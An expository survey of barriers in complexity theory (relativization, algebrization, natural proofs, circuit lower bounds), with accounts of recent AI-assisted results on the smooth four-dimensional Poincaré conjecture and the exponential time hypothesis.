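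By 2023 the smooth version of the conjecture was known to hold in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 and to fail in dimension 7, while dimension 4 was open. The neighbouring dimensions suggested that it was true in dimension 4 too, but other four-dimensional spaces suggested that it was false. Ordinary flat space has one smooth structure in every dimension except four, where it has uncountably many. Topologists had also found exotic versions of many finite four-dimensional spaces, though Manolescu's survey *From Knots to Four-Manifolds* notes that larger spaces were generally easier to handle, and the sphere is the smallest. *Khovanov homology and four-dimensional topology* (Manolescu, 2023) reports that opinions were split.

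Many proposed exotic four-spheres had turned out to be standard, but some of the tests had little chance of refuting the conjecture, so their failure is little evidence about whether exotic four-spheres exist. One strategy was to find a knot that is the edge of a smooth disk in a candidate ball but not in the standard four-dimensional ball. A number called the s-invariant can show that no such disk exists in the standard ball. Manolescu and Lisa Piccirillo applied this idea to a family of 3,375 pairs of knots and found five promising knots. Kai Nakamura then proved that none of the five works, and that the s-invariant could not have disproved the conjecture with any pairs built in that way. An earlier theorem had ruled out the same strategy for another well-known source of candidates.

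In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by showing that exotic four-spheres exist. The main result has a proof in Lean, which constructs a space and rules out every smooth matching with the standard sphere by counting solutions of certain equations from gauge theory, a field that grew out of physics. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres, but the theorem checked in Lean doesn't cover this claim.

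The lead paper takes a different approach, using "lasagna modules", algebraic objects assigned to a four-dimensional space by filling it with surfaces and knots. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recalls defining them with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In 2023 mathematicians could compute them only for simple spaces. *Khovanov homology and exotic 4-manifolds* then used them to distinguish two four-dimensional spaces with edges, where the spaces match continuously but not smoothly. That problem was easier than the one about the sphere, but the same tool carried over to the sphere.

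The neighbouring dimensions were a poor guide to dimension four because the smooth version holds in them for different reasons. In dimension three, every space has essentially one smooth structure, so the smooth and continuous versions are equivalent. In dimensions five and six, there is enough room to keep disks apart, and every gluing of two balls happens to give the standard sphere. In dimension four, gluing two balls also always gives the standard sphere, but there isn't enough room to reduce every candidate to two balls, and a space can have more than one smooth structure. For the continuous version, extrapolating from other dimensions would have given the right answer in dimension three, but no part of Perelman's proof.

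## Relativization: why simulation and diagonalization cannot settle P versus NP

Hamilton's method for the Poincaré conjecture ran into two obstacles, and for years nobody knew whether they could be overcome. In complexity theory, a barrier theorem can show in advance that a method will fail. The first such theorem, from 1975, concerns diagonalization, which had already separated P from a much larger class of problems.

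### Diagonalization

Diagonalization constructs a problem that no program on a given list solves. It numbers the programs and the inputs, then defines the correct answer on input i as the opposite of program i's answer. Program 1 therefore fails on input 1, program 2 fails on input 2, and so on.

Alan Turing used this idea to show that there are problems no computer can solve. In the 1960s Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns adapted his argument to programs with limited time. Their time hierarchy theorem shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about n<sup>100</sup> steps but not in about n<sup>99</sup>.

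The theorem also shows that P differs from EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. A procedure D takes as input the text of a program M followed by n zeros, and simulates M on that same input for up to 2<sup>n</sup> steps. If M outputs yes within that time, D outputs no; otherwise D outputs yes. The simulation takes exponential time, so the problem D solves is in EXP.

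Suppose a polynomial-time program M also solves this problem, and its input is its own text followed by n zeros. If n is large enough, M finishes within 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so D's simulation reaches M's answer and D outputs the opposite. M is therefore wrong on this input. If M's text is 20 symbols long and M takes at most the cube of the input length in steps, 16 zeros are enough, because the input is then 36 symbols long and 36³ (46,656) is less than 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536).

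NP lies between P and EXP, since a computer can solve any problem in NP in exponential time by trying every possible solution. As P and EXP differ, NP must differ from at least one of them. Kolokolova (2016), in *Complexity Barriers as Independence*, notes that nobody has ruled out either NP = P or NP = EXP. The argument above doesn't separate P from NP, because D takes exponential time and nobody has shown that its problem is in NP. But it was natural to hope that a better diagonal argument would produce a problem in NP that no polynomial-time program can solve.

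### Proofs that relativize

If every program in this argument has access to the same oracle, D can still simulate M by making each oracle query that M makes and giving M the answer. The rest of the proof stays the same, so P and EXP differ relative to every oracle.

A proof relativizes if it still works when all the machines in it have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Proofs by simulation usually relativize because they run a program step by step without looking at how it works. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), Fortnow wrote that all the results in complexity theory from the previous two decades relativized, apart from some on interactive proofs.

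P versus NP can be asked relative to any oracle, and the original question is the case in which the oracle gives no help. A relativizing proof would have to give the same answer for every oracle. *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) showed that P equals NP relative to some oracles but not others, so no relativizing proof can settle the original question.

### An oracle that makes P and NP equal

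PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, because a computer can try the possible solutions one after another and reuse the same memory each time. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if a polynomial-time program can translate any other problem in PSPACE into it. Deciding who can force a win in certain two-player games is an example. Let the oracle A answer questions about one PSPACE-complete problem.

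A polynomial-time program with access to A can solve any problem in PSPACE by translating it into a question for A, so P relative to A contains PSPACE.

For any problem in NP relative to A, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, possibly by querying A. A computer with polynomial memory and no oracle can try every possible solution and compute A's answers itself, because A's problem is in PSPACE. So the NP problem is also in PSPACE, and therefore in P relative to A. This means P and NP are equal relative to A.

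### An oracle that separates them

The oracle B is a set of bit strings, and a program can ask whether any given string belongs to it. The problem is to decide, given n zeros, whether B contains a string of length n. This problem is in NP relative to B, because one question is enough to check a proposed string of length n. A polynomial-time program that isn't given a proposed string has 2<sup>n</sup> strings to consider. Baker and colleagues chose B so that every such program fails.

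They start with B empty, list all the polynomial-time programs, and handle one program per stage. At the stage for program M, they choose a length n so large that M doesn't have time to query every string of that length, and larger than any length the earlier programs could have queried. Then they run M on n zeros, with the current B as its oracle.

- If M answers yes, they add nothing. B has no string of length n, so M is wrong.
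- If M answers no, they add a string of length n that M did not ask about. B now has a string of that length, so M is wrong again. M would still answer no, because its run never depended on that string.

Suppose M takes at most n² steps and n is 10. M can ask about at most 100 of the 1,024 strings of length 10, which leaves at least 924 to choose from. Later stages add only strings longer than 1,024 bits. M cannot write down such a string in 100 steps, so later additions cannot change its wrong answer. This construction, which is itself a diagonal argument, makes every polynomial-time program fail on some length, so the problem is not in P relative to B.

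Together, A and B rule out a relativizing proof in either direction. A relativizing proof that P and NP differ would also apply relative to A, where they are equal, and a relativizing proof that they are equal would also apply relative to B, where they differ. Baker and colleagues concluded that ordinary diagonalization was unlikely to separate P from NP, and that studying natural, specific problems offered a better chance.

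Diagonalization fails here because it uses only properties of computation that would stay the same if every computer had access to the oracle A. It is too general, whereas Kummer's method failed on irregular primes because it was too narrow.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power, called Merlin, tries to convince a verifier, called Arthur, that the answer to a question is yes. Arthur has only polynomial time, but he can ask Merlin randomly chosen questions. IP is the class of problems for which Merlin can convince Arthur when the answer is yes, but is very unlikely to when it is no.

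The class coNP consists of the problems in NP with the yes and no answers exchanged. An example is deciding whether a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. A single satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but it is much less clear what short proof could show that no such assignment exists.

In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (1988), Sipser and Fortnow constructed an oracle relative to which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof. Fortnow recalls that they then conjectured that the same is true without an oracle. In 1989, Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan refuted this conjecture by proving that every problem in coNP has an interactive proof. Adi Shamir soon extended the result to IP = PSPACE.

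The new step, called arithmetization, turns a formula into a polynomial. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then x AND y becomes xy, NOT x becomes 1 − x, and x OR y becomes x + y − xy. The unsatisfiable formula (x OR y) AND (NOT x) AND (NOT y), for example, becomes

q(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y).

When x and y are 0 or 1, q is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable exactly when the four values of q add up to 0. But q also has values at other numbers, such as q(5, 3) = (−7)(−4)(−2) = −56, and Arthur can use these to test Merlin:

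1. Merlin adds up q over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x − x². Arthur checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0.
2. Arthur picks a random number for x, say 5, where Merlin's polynomial is −20. Merlin now has to show that q(5, 0) + q(5, 1) = −20.
3. Merlin sends q(5, y), which is −20 + 36y − 16y². Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are −20 and 0, as required.
4. Arthur picks a random number for y, say 3, where this polynomial is −56. He works out q(5, 3) from the formula, gets −56 as well, and accepts.

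Suppose instead that the formula is (x OR y) AND (NOT x), which is true when x is false and y is true. The sum is now 1, but Merlin claims that it is 0. The correct first polynomial is 1 − x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so Merlin has to send a different one, such as x − x². Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, and these agree only at x = 1. For almost any number that Arthur picks, Merlin is left with another false claim to defend. At the end Arthur compares Merlin's last polynomial with the formula itself, and the lie almost certainly comes out. (In the full protocol, they calculate modulo a large prime, and Arthur picks from all the numbers below it.)

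With two variables, Arthur could have tried all four cases. With 100 variables there are 2<sup>100</sup> cases, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds.

The proof does not relativize, because arithmetization fails for formulas that contain oracle queries. The oracle is defined only on strings of 0s and 1s, so it has no value at x = 5. Sipser and Fortnow's theorem was correct, but they were wrong to take it as evidence about what is true without an oracle.

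### Algebrization

In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson found a barrier to arithmetization too. They replaced the ordinary oracle with an algebraic oracle, which also gives the values of a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the original oracle on 0s and 1s. For example, if an oracle's answers about two-bit strings match x OR y, the algebraic oracle can use x + y − xy, which is −7 at (5, 3). The algebraic oracle gives Arthur the values he was missing, so the proof of IP = PSPACE works again. Roughly speaking, a proof algebrizes if it works relative to every algebraic oracle.

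But there is also an algebraic oracle relative to which P and NP are equal. We start with a PSPACE-complete problem, as for A, and extend it to a polynomial in which no variable has a power above 1. A computer with polynomial memory can calculate the values of this polynomial, so the argument for A applies again. Proving that P and NP differ therefore requires a technique that doesn't algebrize.

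Aaronson observes that this barrier explains almost exactly where progress had stopped. NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP, and MA<sub>EXP</sub> is a larger class in which the verifier can also use randomness. Researchers had used algebrizing techniques to prove that some problems in MA<sub>EXP</sub> need circuits of more than polynomial size, but these techniques cannot prove the same for NEXP.

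Chen, Hu and Ren (2025) report in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* that all known lower bounds of this strength for general circuits algebrize. They derive new barriers from a communication problem in which Alice and Bob each have a list of m strings of n bits and must name an n-bit string that is not the bitwise XOR of one of Alice's strings and one of Bob's. The XOR of two strings has a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they agree. If each list has three strings of four bits, the nine pairs give at most nine of the 16 strings, so at least seven answers are correct.

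A random guess is usually right if the lists are short enough. But Chen and colleagues proved that to be wrong far less often than a random guess, Alice and Bob must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to m, which can be vastly larger than n.

The connection with circuits is roughly that each string lists all the outputs of some function, and the strings to avoid belong to functions with small circuits. Naming any other string therefore means finding a function that needs a large circuit. If Alice and Bob each hold half of an oracle, they can work out any value of its algebraic extension by exchanging a few numbers. An algebrizing proof of a lower bound would therefore let them name such a string with little communication, which is impossible in the cases that Chen and colleagues study. The lower bound for MA<sub>EXP</sub>, for example, is proved only for infinitely many input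 lengths, and no algebrizing proof can extend it to all sufficiently large lengths.

### What a barrier theorem rules out

A statement can be true even though it is false relative to some oracle. A recent example concerns BQP, the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. PSPACE contains BQP, and IP = PSPACE, so BQP ⊆ IP. This means that a prover can convince a verifier who has only an ordinary computer of the result of any such quantum computation. Aaronson (2021) asked in *Open Problems Related to Quantum Query Complexity* whether this containment fails relative to some oracle. Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026) constructed such an oracle in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*.

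Bouland and colleagues base their oracle on Forrelation, the problem of deciding whether one function is correlated with the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer can solve it with a few queries to the oracle. To show that Merlin can't convince Arthur of the answer, they write Merlin's best chance of success as a tree that averages over Arthur's random messages and maximizes over Merlin's replies. They prove that the tree's value is nearly the same for correlated functions as for random ones. Aaronson had suggested both Forrelation and the study of such trees five years earlier.

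IP still contains BQP, but the new theorem limits how researchers can improve on the known protocol, in which Merlin needs far more power than a quantum computer has. Researchers would like a protocol that lets a quantum computer play Merlin and doesn't depend on assuming that some cryptographic problem is hard. Any such protocol must include a step that does not relativize. The theorem applies only to a single prover. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) proved that several provers who can't talk to one another can convince Arthur relative to every oracle. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Oral and Podder, 2026) extended the single-prover barrier to problems that a quantum computer can solve with no chance of error.

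After 1975 some people speculated that the axioms of set theory might be too weak to settle P versus NP. According to Fortnow, most researchers had given up this view by 1994 for lack of evidence. A barrier theorem rules out only proofs in which every step is of the type the theorem covers, so diagonalization can still be part of a successful proof. In 2011 Ryan Williams combined a hierarchy theorem with a new algorithm to prove that NEXP contains problems too hard for a certain restricted kind of circuit. As Aaronson explains, this proof gets past relativization, algebrization and a third barrier, natural proofs, which blocks many arguments about circuits.

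Oracle results also depend on the rules for how programs query the oracle. For example, packing several symbols into each memory cell can speed up many programs by any constant factor. This speedup theorem fails relative to some oracles, but only because the usual rules do not let programs pack their queries in the same way. Fortnow notes that the theorem holds again once the rules allow this.

A barrier theorem can also help check a proposed proof. If every program in an argument that P and NP differ is given access to A, at least one step must fail, because the conclusion is false relative to A. If every step still seems to work, the argument contains an error, even if nobody has found it yet.

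For example, someone might argue that solving large sudokus takes exponential time because a program can only try one grid after another. The same reasoning would apply to problems in NP relative to A, but a polynomial-time program with access to A can solve those without trying every candidate. The argument overlooks that a program might learn something from the puzzle itself. A proof that passes this check avoids the barrier but may still be wrong.

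Researchers can use the same check before they have a proof. Aaronson recommends asking what else an approach would prove if it worked, since an approach that would also prove something false cannot succeed. Oracles can also help researchers choose problems. Beigel, Reingold and Spielman concentrated on a question about the complexity class PP mainly because the question was important and no known oracle ruled out a relativizing proof, and they found such a proof.

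P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon. Years of failed attempts are much weaker evidence than a barrier theorem, which also covers arguments nobody has tried. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch asks whether, if AI had failed to solve a problem for ten years, we could safely assume that known techniques are insufficient. He thinks probably not, because AI may not have found all the connections between existing ideas by then, and companies may have stopped trying.

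## Weak circuits and the natural proofs barrier

The relativization barrier rules out proofs that treat programs as black boxes. In the 1980s many theorists therefore turned to Boolean circuits, where a proof can use the details of what each gate does. If some problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size, then P and NP differ.

Functions that need large circuits are very common. An input of 20 bits has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible values, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> yes-or-no functions of 20 bits. But fewer than 2<sup>300,000</sup> circuits have at most 10,000 gates, since each gate has a limited choice of type and inputs. Nearly all functions of 20 bits therefore need more than 10,000 gates. This counting argument doesn't identify any of them, however, and theorists needed a hard function that belongs to NP.

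Complexity theorists planned to weaken the circuits until they could prove a lower bound for a specific function, and then to allow stronger and stronger circuits. The first half worked very well.

### Constant-depth circuits

The depth of a circuit is the number of layers of gates between input and output. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of AND and OR gates, each of which can have any number of inputs. The circuits can also use NOT gates, but these apply only to the input bits and don't count towards the size or depth.

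The best-known lower bound for these circuits concerns parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. For 100 bits, a circuit of depth 2 can use one AND gate for each of the 2<sup>99</sup> inputs with an odd number of 1s, and an OR gate to join them. With one more layer, a circuit can compute parity with about 10,750 gates by splitting the bits into ten blocks of ten, finding the parity of each block, and then finding the parity of the ten results.

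In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that parity is not in AC⁰. Their lower bounds on circuit size were only slightly more than polynomial. Andrew Yao improved them, and Johan Håstad then proved that a circuit of depth d computing the parity of n bits needs at least 2<sup>Ω(n^(1/(d−1)))</sup> gates, where Ω allows for a constant factor in the exponent. Splitting the input into blocks gives circuits of about this size, so the bound is essentially the best possible. It weakens quickly as the depth grows. For a million bits, n<sup>1/(d−1)</sup> is 1,000 at depth 3, 100 at depth 4 and 10 at depth 7.

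The proofs use random restrictions, which fix most of the input bits at random and leave the rest free. Suppose each bit stays free with probability 1/10 and otherwise becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. An AND gate outputs 0 if any input is 0. If it has 40 inputs, the chance that none becomes 0 is 0.55<sup>40</sup>, or about 1 in 24 billion, so the restriction almost certainly makes the gate constant. The same happens to OR gates with many inputs, because an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1.

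Gates with few inputs often survive, but one can rearrange them. For example, (a OR b) AND (a OR c) equals a OR (b AND c). Håstad's switching lemma shows that a further random restriction almost always lets one rewrite an AND of small ORs as an OR of small ANDs. The new OR gate then merges with the OR gates in the layer above, which removes a layer from the circuit.

After enough rounds, the circuit is an OR of small ANDs, or the reverse. Fixing the few inputs of one AND gate so that it outputs 1 makes the circuit output 1, whatever the other free bits are. But parity never becomes constant while any bit is free, because flipping that bit changes the answer. The original circuit therefore did not compute parity.

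This argument works only when the depth is small, because each round fixes most of the remaining free bits. Aaronson notes that it gives no lower bound once the depth reaches about log n / log log n. The argument also needs gates that become constant when a single input is set to the right value. An XOR gate, which outputs the parity of its inputs, never does, since fixing one input leaves the parity of the others or its negation.

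Random restrictions also gave lower bounds for formulas, which are circuits of any depth in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Bella Subbotovskaya proved in 1961 that parity needs formulas of size about n<sup>1.5</sup>. Alexander Andreev proved a lower bound of about n<sup>2.5</sup> for another function in 1987, and later papers raised the exponent to 2.55, 2.63 and then almost 3. Aaronson writes that the method seems unable to prove bounds beyond n³.

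### Gates that count modulo a prime

In 1987 Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved lower bounds for a stronger class, constant-depth circuits that also have gates testing whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by a fixed prime p. If q is a different prime, such a circuit of depth d needs at least 2<sup>Ω(n^(1/2d))</sup> gates to test whether the number of 1s among its n inputs is divisible by q.

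They used polynomials instead of random restrictions. Suppose p = 3 and the function is parity. If 1 stands for false, −1 stands for true, and arithmetic is modulo 3, then parity is the product x₁x₂…x<sub>n</sub>, which is −1 when an odd number of the variables are −1. Smolensky proved that for any small circuit of this kind, some low-degree polynomial agrees with the circuit on most inputs. He also proved that no low-degree polynomial agrees with parity on most inputs.

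For the second part, suppose there is such a polynomial. Since each variable squared is 1, any product of more than half the variables equals the product of all the variables times the ones left out. With five variables, for example, x₁x₂x₃x₄ = (x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅)x₅. If we replace the full product with the low-degree polynomial, we can write every function on the remaining inputs as a polynomial of degree not much above n/2. But there are fewer such polynomials than functions on those inputs, which is a contradiction.

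The proof does not work for divisibility by 6, because it needs a number system with p elements in which division is possible, and no such system has six elements. As late as 2017, nobody had proved that small constant-depth circuits with gates for divisibility by 6 cannot compute the majority function, which outputs 1 when more than half of the inputs are 1.

### Circuits without NOT gates

Theorists also weakened circuits by removing NOT gates. Circuits with only AND and OR gates are monotone, meaning changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0.

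Some NP-complete problems are monotone too. A clique is a set of points in a network with a line between every two of them, and the clique problem is to decide whether a network has a clique of a given size. Adding a line never destroys a clique, so a monotone circuit can solve the problem by checking every candidate set with an AND gate and joining the results with an OR gate. For cliques of 10 points in a network of 100, this takes about 17 trillion AND gates.

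In 1985 Razborov proved that monotone circuits for clique need n<sup>Ω(log n)</sup> gates, which grows faster than any polynomial. Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana raised the bound to exp(Ω((n/log n)<sup>1/3</sup>)) for cliques of about (n/log n)<sup>2/3</sup> points.

Razborov's approximation method goes through a circuit gate by gate and replaces the function at each gate with a simpler one, an OR of a limited number of small ANDs. If there are too many ANDs, the method replaces a group that shares a common core with the core alone. For example, (a AND b AND c) OR (a AND b AND d) OR … becomes a AND b. The new function outputs 1 more often than it should, but the errors are rare on suitably chosen random inputs if the group is large and varied. A small circuit has few gates, so the errors remain rare at the output. But no OR of so few small ANDs comes close to solving clique, so the circuit can't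 be small.

This was a lower bound for an NP-complete problem, and only the restriction to monotone circuits remained to be removed. A proof that NOT gates never greatly reduce the circuit size needed for a monotone function would have implied that P and NP differ. According to Aaronson, theorists thought for some months that this approach might work.

Razborov then proved that NOT gates can make circuits much smaller. In the matching problem, we are given n workers, n jobs and a list of who can do which job, and we must decide whether every worker can have a different job. The problem is monotone, and a computer can solve it in polynomial time, so it has circuits of polynomial size if NOT gates are allowed. But Razborov used his method to show that monotone circuits for it also need n<sup>Ω(log n)</sup> gates.

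One fast way to solve the matching problem uses subtraction, which has no counterpart in monotone circuits. We make a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job, and enter a random number if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise. For two workers and two jobs, with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc. Each term corresponds to one way of assigning the jobs. If neither assignment is possible, both terms are 0 and so is the determinant. Otherwise, the determinant is almost certainly not 0. The determinant of a large table has too many terms to add up one by one, but a computer can find it quickly by subtracting multiples of rows from one another.

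Éva Tardos widened the gap to exponential in 1988, but for a more complicated function. Whether the gap for matching is also exponential remained open for decades. In 2024, *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs* suggested that perhaps nobody had proved an exponential lower bound because none holds. *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching* (Cavalar, Göös and colleagues, 2025) then proved a lower bound of 2<sup>n^(1/3−o(1))</sup>, using Razborov's method with a better way of finding groups of ANDs that share a core.

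Razborov's clique theorem is therefore evidence that monotone circuits are weak, but not that clique is hard for general circuits. His method gave a similar bound for a problem that was known to be easy, and theorists could check this as soon as the method existed, without a barrier theorem.

The method doesn't extend to general circuits either. As *Efficient adversaries* (2026) recounts, Razborov showed in the 1980s that the method cannot prove more than quadratic lower bounds for circuits with NOT gates. Researchers had also shown that a new lower bound for general circuits would follow if every monotone function in AC⁰ had monotone circuits of polynomial size. In 2025, Cavalar and colleagues ruled out this route by finding monotone functions in AC⁰ that have no such circuits.

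Progress on general circuits has been very slow. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), nobody has proved that even one function in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly.

### What makes a proof natural

The constant-depth results had no such obvious flaw, and it seemed reasonable to extend them to stronger gates and greater depth. Razborov and Rudich (1999), in *Natural Proofs*, explained why this was unlikely to succeed. (Their argument first appeared in print in 1993.)

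A proof that some function needs large circuits usually finds a property that the function has and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich describe such a property in terms of the function's truth table, which lists its outputs for all 2<sup>n</sup> inputs. A proof is natural if it uses a property that meets three conditions:

- **Constructive:** a computer can decide from the truth table whether a function has the property, in time polynomial in the length of the table, or 2<sup>O(n)</sup>.
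- **Large:** at least a fraction 2<sup>−O(n)</sup> of all functions of n bits have the property.
- **Useful:** every function with the property needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

For a restricted class such as AC⁰, the third condition concerns only circuits of that class.

The parity proof uses the property that a function never becomes constant when we fix all but k of its input bits, for a suitable k. This property is useful against AC⁰ because we can make any small constant-depth circuit constant by fixing some of its input bits and leaving at least k free.

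It is also constructive. Each bit can be 0, 1 or free, so there are at most 3<sup>n</sup> restrictions to try, fewer than the square of the truth table's length.

The property is large. For example, when n = 20 and k = 6, there are 38,760 ways to choose the free bits and 16,384 ways to fix the others, or about 635 million restrictions. A random function has 64 independent outputs under each restriction, and the chance that they are all equal is 2<sup>−63</sup>. The chance that this happens under at least one restriction is less than one in ten billion. So almost every function, not just parity, has the property that the proof uses.

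In Smolensky's proof, the obvious property is that no low-degree polynomial agrees with the function on most inputs. Nobody knew a fast way to check this, but Razborov and Rudich found another property in the proof, which depends on the rank of a matrix and is easy to compute. They also showed that for every function f, either f or the XOR of f with parity has this property, so at least half of all functions have it.

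Razborov and Rudich examined the known lower bounds for circuits with NOT gates and found that each had a natural version. They could not extend this to lower bounds for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, because no one had found a workable definition of a random monotone function. The counting argument at the start of this section is presumably not natural either. It uses the property of needing a large circuit. That property meets the largeness and usefulness conditions, but nobody knows how to check it quickly.

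Razborov and Rudich also explained why largeness is hard to avoid. Many proofs assign a measure of complexity to each function such that an AND or OR of two functions has at most the sum of their measures. Suppose f has measure t. For any function g,

f = (g AND (NOT g XOR f)) OR (NOT g AND (g XOR f)).

If g is random, each of the four functions g, NOT g, g XOR f and NOT (g XOR f) is random when considered alone. If more than three quarters of all functions had measure below t/4, some choice of g would give all four a measure below t/4, and f would have measure below t. So at least a quarter of all functions have measure t/4 or more. Any proof of this type that shows one function is hard also shows that many others are hard.

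### Why a natural proof would break a code

A pseudorandom generator turns a random seed of k bits into 2k bits that look random. The generator's hardness is roughly the size of the smallest circuit that can distinguish its output from truly random bits. Razborov and Rudich assume that some generator with polynomial-size circuits has hardness at least 2<sup>k^ε</sup>, for some fixed ε > 0. Under this assumption, they prove that no natural proof can show that a function needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

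The proof turns a natural property into a test that breaks G:

1. Build functions from G. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had shown how to do this with a binary tree of depth n. The seed goes at the root. Applying G to it gives 2k bits, of which the first k go to the left child and the last k to the right child, and the same happens at every later node. To find f(y), start at the root, go left for each 0 in y and right for each 1, and output the first bit at the leaf. This takes only n uses of G, so f has a small circuit.
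2. Test the functions. Since f has a small circuit, it doesn't have the natural property. A truly random function has it with probability at least 2<sup>−O(n)</sup>, and a circuit of size 2<sup>O(n)</sup> can check it. The property therefore distinguishes these functions from random ones.
3. Find the step that makes the difference. Starting at the top of the tree, replace the outputs of G with truly random bits, one output at a time. After about 2<sup>n</sup> steps, the function is completely random. The probability of having the property rises from 0 to at least 2<sup>−O(n)</sup> in total, so at some step it rises by at least this amount divided by 2<sup>n</sup>. That step replaces a single output of G with random bits, so the same test can tell the two apart.

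The resulting circuit breaks G and has size 2<sup>O(n)</sup>. Razborov and Rudich can choose n to be any small power of k, because a circuit whose size is polynomial in k is then still polynomial in n. For example, if k is 10,000 and n is its square root, the truth table has 2<sup>100</sup> entries and there are 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible seeds. If n is a smaller power of k than k<sup>ε</sup>, the test contradicts the assumed hardness of G.

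A natural proof is therefore self-defeating, because proving that a function is hard in this way would also give a fast way to solve problems that cryptographers believe are hard. AC⁰ lower bounds avoid this obstacle because AC⁰ circuits are too weak to compute pseudorandom functions of this strength. But Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compute them, assuming that factoring or the discrete logarithm problem is hard enough. Progress on lower bounds for constant-depth circuits had stopped just short of this class.

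Some versions of the barrier need no assumption. One concerns the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent x given g and g<sup>x</sup> modulo a prime. If this problem is easy, there is no exponential lower bound to prove, and if it is hard, it can be used to build pseudorandom functions that rule out a natural proof. Razborov and Rudich concluded that no natural proof can show that the problem needs exponential-size circuits.

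Razborov and Rudich also explained why Razborov and Smolensky had needed new methods to handle XOR gates. Constant-depth circuits can check from a function's truth table whether it has the property used in the parity proof. Razborov and Rudich proved that no property these circuits can check gives a superpolynomial lower bound for constant-depth circuits with XOR gates. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) finds a limit even for circuits without XOR gates. At depth 20, Håstad's bound has n<sup>1/19</sup> in the exponent, and proofs using properties that constant-depth circuits can check cannot raise this to n<sup>7/15</sup>.

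### The refuted exponential time hypothesis

The conclusion of Razborov and Rudich's main theorem depends on an assumption, which might be false. In October 2026 a well-known hardness assumption turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for some constant c greater than 0.

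On 26 October, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes this hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as

2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>.

The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n. A day later, *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented a refutation found by a Claude model. Both companies' results have Lean proofs, although OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound.

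The natural proofs barrier still holds because it requires much less hardness. Its assumption allows ε to be 0.01, for example, while the hypothesis required the exponent to be proportional to n. The new exponent is still larger than n<sup>0.99</sup> for large n. When n is 2<sup>10,000</sup>, √log n is 100 and log log n is about 13, so the exponent is about 0.13n, ignoring the constant factor, while n<sup>0.99</sup> is n divided by 2<sup>100</sup>.

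A generator's seed is easy to check, so one could search for it by translating the problem into 3-SAT, but the translation adds variables. If a seed of 1,000 bits leads to a formula with a million variables, an algorithm that takes slightly less than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> steps is far slower than trying all 2<sup>1,000</sup> seeds. Fortnow makes the same point about other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A general threat would require solving 3-SAT in 2<sup>n^o(1)</sup> steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and the new algorithm is much slower than that.

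The algorithm has no practical effect on cryptography either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning from the exponential time hypothesis to a weaker one that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. They show that the weaker hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>n^(1−ε)</sup> steps for any fixed ε greater than 0. Many results that depended on the exponential time hypothesis still hold under the weaker one, with a slightly smaller exponent.

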